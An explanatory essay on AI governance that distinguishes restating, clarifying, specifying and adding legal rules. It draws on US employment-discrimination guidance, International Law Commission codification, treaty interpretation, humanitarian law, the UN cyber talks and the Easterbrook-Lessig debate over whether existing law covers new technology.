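# Restating old rules versus writing new ones in AI governance texts

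## What is the difference between restating a rule and making a new one?

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, official guidance, declarations and company policies relevant to how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of this law is older than the technology. Laws against discrimination, fraud and negligence usually apply whether or not the wrongdoer used a computer. Governments and international bodies can therefore declare that existing law covers AI, or they can create new duties. Many of their texts on AI consist mostly of declarations that existing law applies.

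US employment law provides a typical example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, enforced by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discusses how existing Title VII requirements may apply when employers use AI to select staff. The document did not change the statute's prohibition, but an employer who read it might still have learned something and changed its practice. A simple division between old and new rules therefore does not describe the document very well.

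### Four steps and a test

Restating or reaffirming a rule means saying again that it applies, without changing what anyone must do. Clarifying a rule means settling a disputed question about what an existing rule means or covers. Specifying a rule means turning a general duty into concrete steps, such as a test, a record or a time limit. Adding a rule means creating a duty, prohibition, right or remedy that did not exist before.

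These are steps on a scale, and adjacent steps can differ only slightly. A clarification settles a question one way, so anyone who had relied on the other answer learns that they have a duty they thought they didn't have. A specification keeps the aim of a duty but limits the ways of meeting it, and the more it limits them, the more it resembles a new duty.

One way to classify a clause is to imagine removing it and see whose duties, rights or remedies would change. If nobody's would, the clause restates existing law. If an old dispute would reopen, the clause clarifies the law. If a general duty would remain but lose its concrete steps, the clause specifies that duty. If a duty or remedy would disappear, the clause adds a new one. The answer depends on the law that existed before the clause, so the same words can be a restatement in one country and an addition in another.

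US courts use a related test to decide when an agency may issue a rule without first inviting public comment. It may do so if the rule only interprets existing law. One question is whether the agency would have an adequate legal basis for enforcement without the new rule. *American Min. Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Admin* (D.C. Circuit, 1993) concerned a regulation that required mine operators to report any lung disease within ten days of its being "diagnosed". When operators asked whether an X-ray reading counted, the mine safety agency replied in a series of letters that it did if the miner had a history of exposure to harmful dust and the X-ray reached a certain grade on a 12-point international scale. Industry associations sued. The court held that the letters only interpreted the regulation, because an interpretation may draw sharper lines than the text it interprets. On the four-step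 scale, the letters both clarified (an X-ray can be a diagnosis) and specified (this grade or higher). An operator who had never thought of an X-ray as a diagnosis still had to start sending reports. The court acknowledged that earlier judges had called the line between interpreting and making rules "fuzzy".

### One hiring tool, five clauses

In this invented example, a firm buys an AI tool from a vendor and uses it to screen job applicants. The country's discrimination law already forbids hiring practices that put one sex at a disadvantage without a good job-related reason, and rejected applicants can sue. Lawyers there disagree about whether an employer is legally responsible for a tool that somebody else built. Parliament is considering five clauses.

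1. *Discrimination law applies to hiring with AI.* This clause restates. Without it, the firm owes its applicants exactly what it owed them before.
2. *An employer answers for a hiring tool that it buys from a vendor.* This clarifies. Without the clause, the argument goes on until a court settles it. With the clause, the firm can no longer point to the vendor, and a rejected applicant knows whom to sue.
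3. *Each year, an employer must compare the rates at which its tool selects women and men.* This specifies. Without it, the firm must still avoid discrimination but may decide for itself how to check, or whether to check at all.
4. *The Labor Inspectorate may fine an employer whose tool discriminates.* This adds a remedy. The firm owes applicants the same treatment as before, but an official can now act even if no applicant can afford a lawsuit.
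5. *An employer must register a hiring tool before using it.* This adds a duty. A firm with a perfectly fair tool breaks the law if it forgets to register.

The yearly comparison is the lower selection rate divided by the higher. Suppose that 40 women and 60 men apply, and the tool passes 12 of the women and 30 of the men. The selection rate is 12/40, or 30%, for women and 30/60, or 50%, for men. The ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate.

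Unlike the invented clause, US guidelines set a threshold. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 50% is 40%, or 16 of the 40 women, so the tool falls four women short. This is only evidence, because with numbers this small a few applicants decide the result, and the employer may have a good job-related reason for the gap.

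The comparison clause is the hardest of the five to classify, because the answer depends largely on what happens when a firm breaches it. If skipping the comparison only counts against the firm in a discrimination suit, the clause specifies how to meet an existing duty. If the inspectorate can fine the firm for skipping it even when the tool is fair, the clause comes close to creating a new duty.

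The four-fifths rule belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines' stated purpose in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) is to help employers comply with federal discrimination law, so they effectively specify existing law. The agencies then issued the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, intended "to clarify and interpret, but not to modify" the guidelines.

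These guidelines may soon disappear, which would come close to applying the strike-out test to a real text. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, effective January 2027. By October the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers would lose a familiar standard but would still be liable for disparate impact (the harm that a neutral-looking policy does to a protected group), as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, because that liability does not come from the guidelines. The test is imperfect, though, because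 the Justice Department's lawyers object to how the agency reads the statute itself. If courts came to agree with them, the general duty would shrink, leaving less for guidelines to specify.

### Binding force, savings clauses and references

The five clauses would have these effects only in a binding text, meaning one that creates legal duties, such as a statute or a treaty. In a non-binding text, such as a declaration, even the registration clause would not change the firm's legal position. A rule can be new without being binding, since a declaration can propose something that no law has ever required. A treaty can also repeat duties its parties already have.

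A binding text can also contain sentences that impose no obligation. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU legislation, quotes a regulation saying that public authorities "should" set an example when they specify their requirements for products, to encourage the use of eco-labelled goods. The guide classes this provision as a wish that imposes no obligation and belongs in a recommendation. Conversely, a binding text can make a voluntary technical standard compulsory, as when an EU act requires manufacturers to measure the tar in cigarettes by a named method of ISO, the international standards body.

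The same manual advises against restating existing law in binding acts at all. It calls repetition pointless, and also dangerous because readers who notice a change of wording may presume that the legislator wanted a different result, so a careless restatement can change the law.

A savings clause in a new text leaves certain existing laws untouched; the EU AI Act has several. Suppose the invented parliament writes, "This act does not affect data protection law." The clause has no effect unless the two laws conflict. If they do, a court might otherwise let the newer law prevail, and the clause prevents that, so a clause that seems only to repeat existing law can still decide a case. The European Union manual cautions about the usual formula, "without prejudice to", because its consequences are often unclear and the two acts may contradict each other. The formula is unnecessary where the other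 law ranks higher, as the EU treaties do, because the higher law applies anyway.

A clause that refers to another law can mean either that law as it stood on a given date or that law as the legislature may amend it in the future. EU drafters call the first a static reference and the second a dynamic one. References from one EU act to another are dynamic unless the drafters provide otherwise, so nobody can know in advance what the referring act will later require.

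The choice between a moving and a fixed reference can change a clause's place on the scale. Suppose that parliament enacts the restating clause from the hiring example and some years later repeals part of its discrimination law. A moving reference would carry the change over to AI hiring, but a fixed one may preserve the old protection for AI hiring alone. The clause, which only restated the law when it was adopted, would then add to it even though its wording had not changed. Drafters therefore have to maintain their references. In July 2026 OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed mentions of the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring regulations to match the opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel.

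### Codification and progressive development

International lawyers have long argued about the same distinction under other names. In 1947 the UN General Assembly created the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, and gave it two tasks, progressive development and codification. Article 15 of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission* separates them "for convenience". Progressive development means preparing draft treaties on subjects that international law does not yet regulate, or on which states' practice has not yet developed the law sufficiently. Codification means "more precise formulation and systematization" (quoted in the International Law Commission's *About the Commission*) of rules in fields that already have extensive state practice, precedent and doctrine.

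Much of what the International Law Commission codifies is customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. Writing such a rule down requires choosing words, and that choice settles questions that practice had left open. According to the commission, enthusiasts for codification hoped that written law would remove uncertainty by filling gaps and making abstract principles precise. But making a principle precise already involves specifying what it left open, and filling a true gap adds to the law.

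While drafting rules on the law of the sea, the International Law Commission tried to label each article as either restating an existing rule or making a new one. It had to "abandon the attempt" because several articles did not wholly belong to either category (International Law Commission, 1956). Opinions could differ widely on whether practice had developed far enough to establish a rule, and some articles started from a recognized principle and then went beyond it. In *Codification, Progressive Development, or Scholarly Analysis*, the legal scholar Sean Murphy (2012) adds that most fields contain both settled rules and gaps, and that even in the 1940s people recognized the difference between restating and making rules as one of degree.

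The label affects a rule's authority, because a customary rule generally binds states whether or not they sign anything, while a new treaty rule needs their consent. As long as the commission's drafts went on to become treaties, states gave that consent, and mixing old and new rules did little harm. In 2001, however, the commission finished its articles on state responsibility and recommended only that the General Assembly take note of them for the time being. Murphy recounts that critics worried contestable developments would now pass for existing law, with the commission acting as legislator. Ten years later the commission completed similar articles on international organizations, and this time it warned in its commentary that several rested on limited practice and leaned towards progressive development.

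The strike-out test has the same weakness because it depends on knowing what the law already requires. States that disagree about that will also disagree about what a clause changes. This problem has come up in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without a human operator intervening.

### Ethical obligations

The scale from restating a rule to making a new one applies to ethical obligations as well as legal ones. A declaration that AI developers should be honest about what their systems can do restates a duty that almost everyone accepts. A code of conduct might go further by clarifying whether silence about a known fault counts as dishonesty, or by specifying which faults a developer should disclose.

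A developer who breaks an ethical obligation may face criticism, lost customers or unhappy staff, but no court will enforce the obligation or award damages unless a law or contract also covers the conduct. For ethical obligations, the strike-out test therefore has to be applied to moral duties and claims instead of legal ones. A public promise can change those, because people who rely on it gain grounds for complaint they would not otherwise have had. Repeating a principle that everyone already holds usually gives them no new grounds.

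### What counts as delay

Critics often say that restatements waste time. Lawmaking is slow in any case, so this charge needs a narrow meaning. A restatement causes delay when agreement on it holds up or replaces a new rule that many parties are ready to adopt. Anyone alleging delay has to identify a reasonably definite rule and parties who were prepared to accept it, and then show that the restatement postponed or replaced that rule. If the rule would have failed anyway, the restatement did not delay it. The definition requires many willing parties, not all, which matters in bodies where a single objector can block a decision.

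Slow progress toward a treaty does not by itself count as delay under this definition. The International Law Commission sent the General Assembly draft articles on the immunity of states from foreign courts in 1991, and the Assembly adopted a convention only in 2004. A committee refined the draft in the meantime, and no restatement held it up. Failure to produce a treaty does not by itself count either. In 1989 the commission recommended a conference to turn its draft articles on diplomatic couriers into a treaty. In 1995 the Assembly merely brought the draft to states' attention, and by the time Murphy wrote, nobody had taken it further. This outcome would count as delay only if many states had been ready for the treaty and had settled for a restatement instead.

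The Hague Codification Conference of 1930 came nearer to delay. Governments there could not agree on the breadth of the territorial sea, the belt of water over which a coastal state is sovereign, so they concluded no treaty even on the points they had agreed. In 1956 the International Law Commission called this a mistake and hoped that states would not repeat it. The agreed rules went to waste because of a disagreement. It would have been delay if the governments had signed a declaration reaffirming the existing law of the sea and dropped the agreed articles because the declaration seemed to be enough.

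## What can a restated rule do that the original rule did not?

A pure restatement doesn't change anyone's duties, but it can change what happens when people disagree about those duties or have never heard of them. These effects depend on things like who agreed to the text and how precise it is, and restating a rule can also do harm.

### Settling disputes

A restatement ends a dispute when those who took the other side accept it. It has then become a clarification, even if its wording only repeats the rule. For example, in 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous waste, adopted an amendment to ban exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones. The ban would take effect once three-quarters of the parties had accepted it, but the treaty did not make clear whether this meant three-quarters of the parties in 1995 or of the growing membership.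 In 2011, the parties settled the dispute by agreeing by consensus to use the 1995 membership (International Law Commission, 2018). The treaty's wording stayed the same, but the ban took effect in 2019, when a count based on current membership would still have blocked it.

Japan accepted this way of counting for that amendment only, so the question could come up again with the next one. A restatement also settles nothing if its wording is compatible with both sides' positions. For example, states that disagree about whether a law covers AI can all sign a declaration that "applicable law" applies.

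### Guiding interpretation

The Basel decision carried legal weight because of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31(3)(a), an interpreter must take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how it applies. Under Article 31(3)(b), the interpreter must also consider the parties' later practice in applying the treaty, if that practice establishes their agreement on its meaning. Such an agreement need not be legally binding, according to the International Law Commission's conclusions on these provisions, which are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018). A non-binding declaration can therefore help establish what a binding treaty means.

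The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but its main prohibition does not specify what the agents must harm. In 1991 the parties specified that it covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. After that, a state that stockpiled a crop disease for use against an enemy's harvest could hardly argue that the treaty covered only agents that harm people.

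Before relying on a restatement in this way, an interpreter needs to check whether all the parties accepted it. If only some did, it is a supplementary aid under Article 32, which an interpreter may use but does not have to. The interpreter also needs to check whether the parties took a position on the treaty's meaning at all. For example, parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention once agreed on a list of ways to pay for regulating tobacco products, such as license fees and designated taxes. The International Law Commission infers that they considered these options compatible with the treaty, but no party has to adopt any of them.

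The weight of an agreement also depends on how clear and specific it is. A statement that existing treaties apply to AI is not very clear or specific. An interpreter can use it to conclude that a treaty is not confined to older technology, but not to work out what the treaty requires of someone who builds or uses an AI system.

### Supplying evidence of custom

Proving customary international law takes evidence of a general practice and of its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). Written texts can help show both. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which contains the International Law Commission's conclusions, lists three ways a treaty rule can come to match custom. The treaty may have codified an existing custom, completed one that was still forming, or set out a rule that states later turned into custom.

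In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, so that every point on a boundary would lie equally far from the nearest coasts of the two countries. Because the German coast curves inward, the lines would have met fairly close to shore and left Germany with a small wedge. The equidistance rule appeared in a 1958 convention that Germany had signed but never ratified. Denmark and the Netherlands cited the convention as evidence that the rule had become custom and bound Germany anyway.

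The International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, first found that the convention had neither recorded an existing custom nor completed an emerging one, because the International Law Commission had proposed the rule with considerable hesitation and partly as an experiment. The court then asked whether states had created a custom since 1958. That would have taken extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states most affected, and signs that states thought the law required it.

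*Professor Baxter's Legacy* (Thirlway, 2017) points out that the judges had heard of fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance. But over half of the states concerned belonged to the convention or soon joined it. The court reasoned that these states were presumably applying the convention, so their conduct proved nothing about custom, and it held that the rule did not bind Germany.

The result might have been different if the drafting record had shown states agreeing that equidistance was already law. Such a record is evidence of *opinio juris*, and the International Law Commission gives it more weight when more states took part in the negotiations. For the rule to be customary law, states must also follow it in practice.

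Similarly, resolutions and declarations cannot create custom by themselves, but one that claims to declare existing law can show that the states supporting it accept the rule. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that a series of General Assembly resolutions fell short of establishing *opinio juris* that using such weapons is illegal, because several had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. States that pass a restatement over opposition may therefore create evidence that the rule is in doubt.

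Repeating a rule in many treaties is ambiguous evidence too. Guinea argued before the same court that the large number of investment treaties had changed the customary rules on protecting foreign investors. The court replied that the treaties "could equally show the contrary", since states may sign treaties because general law does not give them what they want.

### Enforcement, notice and survival

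A restatement can add a way to enforce an old rule. In 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed that genocide is a crime under international law, and states confirmed this in the Genocide Convention of 1948. The convention also added a clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. Bosnia used that clause to sue Serbia, and in 2007 the court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. Confirming the prohibition without adding the clause would have given Bosnia nowhere to sue.

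A restatement without such a clause gives nobody new powers, but it can redirect existing ones. In 2023, for example, four US agencies announced that the authority they already had covered automated systems.

Restatements can also reach people who did not know the rule. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law changes behavior partly through what it communicates, apart from any penalty. A new law can reveal what other people disapprove of or consider dangerous. Law can also help people coordinate. Two drivers approaching a crossing both want to avoid a crash, and a yield sign helps each predict what the other will do, even if no police officer is near.

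In 2005 McAdams and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the coordination effect with a game in which each of two players wanted the other to give way, but both did worst if neither gave way. A message that pointed to one outcome made that outcome more likely, even when the players knew a random device had picked it. This suggests that words can influence people whose interests partly conflict, even without sanctions.

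This evidence gives only limited support for restating AI rules, because the players had a shared interest in avoiding the worst outcome. A company that profits from breaking a rule and is unlikely to be caught has no comparable reason to follow a reminder. A restatement also informs only people who did not already know what it says. In the hiring example, the employer would learn that discrimination law covers AI tools only if it had thought otherwise or had never considered the question.

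Finally, a restated rule can still apply when the original no longer exists or cannot be used. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over its support for armed rebels. The United States had excluded certain disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court could not apply the UN Charter's ban on force. The judges instead applied the ban in customary international law, holding in 1986 that a customary rule continues to exist after states write it into a treaty, even between the parties to that treaty.

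The same reasoning makes it harder for a state to escape a rule by leaving a treaty. If the treaty matches an established custom, a state that quits would normally stay bound by the custom, although later practice can change it. A state can exempt itself from a custom by objecting persistently, but a committee of the International Law Association, quoted in *Withdrawing from International Custom*, found fairly widespread agreement that this works only while the custom is emerging. In domestic law, a reference to a rule as it stood on a certain date can preserve the rule after its repeal, and such a reference in a contract can do the same between two companies.

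### Omission, paraphrase and Baxter's paradox

When drafters restate only some rules, readers may conclude that the others do not apply. This worry came up in 2025 in UN talks on cybersecurity. Earlier texts had promoted the use of information technology for "exclusively peaceful" purposes, and the United States, Brazil and others wanted to soften the phrase because states were already using cyber operations in conflicts. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, Iran, Pakistan, China and others feared that a weaker phrase would seem to legitimize force. Negotiators dropped "exclusively" and added a reference to international law.

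Drafters can reduce this risk by saying that their list is incomplete. The best-known example is the Martens clause, from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It keeps people under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that a treaty on war does not cover. A court can apply such a clause, but the clause offers less protection against an official who reads only the list.

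A paraphrase can also weaken a rule. In 2015 a group of UN cyber experts noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (the duty to tell civilians from fighters), but added the qualifier "where applicable". Military lawyers would call these principles binding in any armed conflict, while the qualifier makes it unclear where they apply.

Legally, a loose paraphrase does not amend a treaty. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution, parties who agree on a reading are presumed to intend to interpret the treaty, not to modify it. Under the same conclusions, however, an agreed interpretation can still narrow the range of possible meanings. If every party accepted a weaker wording, a court might demand less in a borderline case. Quoting the original word for word avoids the problem. Diplomats do argue over single words. During the talks on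 autonomous weapons in 2026, for example, Türkiye made a statement about the word "must".

In 1970, Richard Baxter, an American professor of international law, described a drawback peculiar to treaties. Suppose states write a rule into a treaty while it is still becoming custom. Proving the custom requires showing that states follow the rule because they believe general law demands it. The conduct of the treaty's parties does not count as proof, since they may only be keeping their treaty promise. As more states join, fewer remain whose conduct could prove the custom. The most widely accepted treaty rules would then be the hardest to prove as custom, which matters to anyone who wants to hold a state outside the treaty to them.

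A widely joined treaty leaves more evidence of custom than the number of states outside it suggests. Dealings between a party and a non-party also count as evidence, because the treaty does not normally govern them. Suppose 170 of 190 states have joined, leaving 20 outside. The 190 states form 190 × 189 / 2 = 17,955 pairs, and 170 × 169 / 2 = 14,365 of these consist of two parties. Dealings within the other 3,590 pairs, or 20% of the total, can still reveal a custom. If 189 states join, only 189 pairs remain, or about 1%. The calculation helps only with rules about how states treat each other. If a rule concerns how a state treats its own people, there are no pairs to examine.

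Thirlway also argues that the court in the *North Sea* cases was wrong to discount states that drew a boundary before joining the 1958 convention, because they had no treaty duty at the time. He would also measure support for the rule among non-parties alone. If 85% of them follow it (17 of the 20 in the example), that may be general enough. The legal scholar James Crawford went further and suggested presuming *opinio juris* when a great many states join a treaty. A claims commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea did this for the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect victims of war. Thirlway points out that these are humanitarian treaties, which a state may fail to join out of inertia or political prejudice without rejecting their principles. Crawford would also count what treaty parties say about custom. Thirlway doubts that this amounts to practice, because a state already bound by a treaty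 cannot say that custom made it act.

The customary ban on the use of force is hard to prove because nearly every state belongs to the UN. *Baxter's Paradox & the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force* identifies the main problem as finding enough practice and *opinio juris* outside the Charter. Even so, Thirlway knows of no dispute between states that depended on the paradox, and it does not arise if the custom existed before the treaty. It is therefore mainly a problem when states write down new or emerging rules. Non-binding declarations, which make up much of AI governance, also avoid it, since they create no treaty duty that could explain states' conduct.

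### The Geneva conference of 1974–77

The Diplomatic Conference on the Reaffirmation and Development of International Humanitarian Law, held in Geneva in four sessions from 1974 to 1977, openly set out to restate old rules and make new ones in the same text. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, protects civilians and limits how the parties may fight. Its main treaties, the Geneva Conventions of 1949, chiefly protected people who had fallen into enemy hands, and much of the law on how to fight dated from 1907. The conference produced two additional protocols, and Additional Protocol I covers wars between states.

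Two neighboring articles show both halves of the conference's title. Article 35 opens with the principle that the parties to a conflict do not have an unlimited right to choose their "methods or means of warfare". The Hague Regulations of 1907 contained nearly the same sentence about "means of injuring the enemy", and courts had long treated those regulations as customary law, so states would owe this duty even without the opening of Article 35. Article 35 does change the wording slightly, and "methods" makes it clearer that the principle covers tactics as well as weapons.

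Article 36 introduced a new requirement that a state studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. No other general treaty requires this review. A party that skips it breaches the protocol even if the weapon turns out to be lawful, much like the firm that forgets to register a fair hiring tool. The article therefore does more than specify the duty not to use illegal weapons, though a state can hardly meet that duty if it never checks its weapons. The United States, which has never ratified the protocol, set up its own reviews in 1974 and can treat them as national policy.

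The United States and Britain declared that the rules established or introduced by the protocol did not regulate nuclear weapons. On that view, the protocol's rules could limit nuclear weapons only where they reaffirmed existing law. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice noted that the protocol had not replaced the customary rules that apply to all weapons, including nuclear ones, and that all states are bound by the protocol's rules that merely expressed existing custom. The protocol does not label its articles as old or new, however, so lawyers have had to sort them one by one.

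### The UN cyber talks

In the UN's talks on cybersecurity, states argued for years over a restatement much shorter than the protocol. The talks began in groups of governmental experts, separate from the group of the same name on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the cyber experts agreed for the first time that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of information technology. The General Assembly welcomed their report. In 2015 another group added four principles from IHL (humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction) but did not mention IHL by name.

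The next group failed to agree on a report in 2017, partly because its members disagreed over how international law applies. According to Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, Russia, China, Cuba and several other countries objected to the term "international humanitarian law".

In 2021 the UN Group of Governmental Experts finally named international humanitarian law, noting that it applies only in armed conflict. The group also recalled the four principles and called for more study of how and when they apply (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026). It added that recalling the principles did not legitimize or encourage conflict (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2021). A working group open to all UN members continued the talks until July 2025.

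States had several reasons to fight over naming international humanitarian law (IHL), even though naming it appeared to change nothing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL, held that IHL unquestionably limits cyber operations during armed conflict, just as it limits the use of any other weapon.

Some objectors took the sentence applying international humanitarian law (IHL) to cyber operations as a kind of permission to fight in cyberspace. IHL forbids attacks on civilians but accepts that the parties to a war will attack each other's forces, so states that endorsed the sentence might seem to accept computer networks as a normal place to fight. ICT4Peace's *Incremental Progress Or Circular Motion* (2021) describes this argument, and in 2025 Cuba and China still warned of militarizing cyberspace.

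CCDCOE's *International humanitarian law (jus in bello)*, from a NATO-accredited research center, gives the standard answer that recognizing IHL does not endorse cyberwar. IHL's purpose is to reduce suffering once fighting has started, so it applies whether or not a war is lawful. This is correct as law, since the UN Charter separately governs whether states may use force at all, but it doesn't fully answer the objectors, who were worried about the political signal. Supporters also wanted the sentence partly for its signal, as a public reminder to protect civilians. In 2021 the experts met the objection with, in effect, a savings clause. The word "only", which limited IHL to armed conflict, served a similar purpose. According to the ICRC, the foremost point delegations raised in an earlier round was that IHL applies only during armed conflict.

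The sentence also affected the argument over a new treaty. One group of states, including Japan, Australia and the EU's members, held that existing law was sufficient and that states lacked only a common understanding of it. Another group, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, saw gaps that only a binding instrument could fill. Each existing rule that the UN confirmed for cyberspace made those gaps look smaller. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that when the talks closed, Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application of international law to the digital sphere" and called for a universal convention.

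The words could also matter in a later legal dispute. All UN members are parties to the Charter, so a text they adopt by consensus might count as an agreement on how to interpret the Charter. States were therefore more suspicious of specific sentences than of general ones. Under an early draft of the 2025 report, a cyber operation could be a use of force if its scale and effects were comparable to those of a physical operation that counts as one. The victim of a cyberattack that wrecked a power station could have cited that test. Russia, Cuba, Iran and others asked for the sentence to be removed, and the final report left it out but kept the general reaffirmation of the ban on force.

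IHL fared little better in the final report. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, the report lists it among the subjects on which states expressed diverse views. According to Digital Watch, the report omits the affirmation that IHL applies, which dozens of states had requested. Canada "profoundly regretted" that the report did not capture the agreement it had seen in the room. States are still bound by IHL, because a non-binding report cannot repeal a treaty or a custom. But a government that wants to dispute whether IHL applies can now cite the recorded disagreement, just as it could cite the failure of 2017. A failed request for a restatement can therefore leave a rule's supporters worse off than if they had not asked.

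The earlier restatements had some effect on the talks. Once states had agreed that international law applies, many moved on to discussing how it applies. The number of states taking part in the legal discussions rose from 44 at the working group's first session to 73 at its last. The African Union adopted a common position for its 55 members, and the EU also issued one. Such positions are useful evidence of *opinio juris*, but they show changes in what governments argue. It is much harder to know whether any government called off a cyber operation because of them.

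There is little sign that the restatements delayed a treaty. Russia's concept for a convention had five co-sponsors in 2023 (Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela), and some other states, including China and Iran, supported it. Many states considered talk of new rules premature. With so few states ready to adopt a treaty, it would probably have stalled anyway. The 2025 report also leaves open the possibility of further binding obligations.

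The talks have since moved to a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive plenary session in July 2026. According to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, the ICRC reaffirmed there that IHL covers cyber operations involving AI. It also asked states to assess whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities call for additional legal limits.

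## When is existing law enough for AI, and when does it leave a gap?

Restating a rule helps only if the rule works when people apply it. Some lawyers expect existing law to handle nearly every problem AI causes, while others see gaps that no restatement can fill. Much of their argument repeats a 1990s dispute about the internet.

### Easterbrook and the law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a US federal judge, told a 1996 conference on the law of cyberspace that the field had no real subject. *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996) compares it to a course on horse law. Courts decide many cases about horses, including sales, kicks, races and veterinary care. But the rules come from contract, property and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and even a future horse trader would do better to study those. Easterbrook advised developing sound intellectual property law and then applying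 it to computer networks.

The general argument that existing law is enough has three premises: general rules do not depend on the technology, courts can adapt them, and rules written for a specific technology become outdated quickly and may serve lobbyists.

General rules can apply regardless of the technology involved. The legal scholar Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or an advanced device. However, general rules give less guidance, which Bennett Moses (2007) illustrates with car brakes in *Recurring Dilemmas*. A law that requires anti-lock brakes favors one technology. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance treats all brakes alike, but it would wrongly exclude a future car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A duty to preserve human life would never need updating, but it would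 give a carmaker almost no guidance. Similarly, a government can more safely declare that a duty covers AI when the duty is broad, but developers then learn less from the declaration.

Courts can adapt old rules to new technology. US courts once admitted business records as evidence only if they were original entries or first permanent copies. Computers overwrite their records, so many courts changed the rule to admit printouts. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law, which requires reasonable care against foreseeable injury, already governs AI developers and can grow to meet new harms. But courts have to wait for somebody to sue, and different courts may disagree. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeals court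 gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property.

Special rules can become outdated quickly and can favor interest groups. These are good reasons to draft them carefully, but they don't show that the old rules are adequate. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant copying onto digital tape. People soon moved to copying over the internet, most of which the act didn't cover. Easterbrook expected what he knew about cyberspace to be out of date within five years. He also worried about interest groups, and noted that copyright law has a special provision for agricultural fairs. But interest groups can also lobby for a restatement when existing law suits them.

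Easterbrook wanted more than restatements. He favored making unclear rules clearer and creating property rights where none existed, for example in internet domain names. These proposals are clarifications and additions on the four-step scale.

### Lessig's reply

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who heard the talk, replied that old rules often depend on facts that nobody wrote into them. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) gives the example of laws against selling pornography to children. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website's operator at the time could not. The same prohibition therefore protected children less well online.

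Lessig identified four constraints on behavior: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture. Architecture means the physical world or, online, the software and hardware that determine what people can do. If the architecture changes, a law that relied on it may stop working. Lawmakers can then change the law or require a change in the software, such as having browsers signal to websites when the user is a minor.

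Lessig also supplied some evidence for Easterbrook's side. In 1998 Congress banned circumventing the technology that protects copyrighted works. The ban applied even to people who wanted to use a work in a way copyright law allows, so the special rule went further than the law it was meant to support.

The exchange suggests looking for gaps by identifying the assumptions behind the old rule. Many legal rules are based on the assumptions that a human acts, that the human has intentions, that a court can find out what happened, that acting takes effort, and that money can repair the damage. AI can make each of these assumptions false.

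### Four ways that technology outruns law

Most inventions need no legal response. Bennett Moses's example is the electric can opener. She sorts the legal problems that technical change does cause into four types.

- **Conduct that nobody had regulated.** Cars created a need for traffic rules, which nobody could have written usefully before there was traffic.
- **Uncertainty.** A rule that gives custody to a child's "mother" was clear until in vitro fertilization allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth.
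- **Rules that cover too much or too little.** The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with a present disability. Genetic tests let employers reject healthy people who might become ill later.
- **Obsolete rules.** Some US states let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had fenced their land, which was meant to keep the range open. Cheap barbed wire then let farmers enclose it.

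Clarifying existing law can resolve uncertainty, but the other problems usually call for a new or amended rule. In 1995, for example, the EEOC stated in its compliance manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act already covered genetic discrimination. The Supreme Court later read the act in a way that seemed to reject this view, and in 2008 Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination. Restating an obsolete rule can also do harm by giving it new authority.

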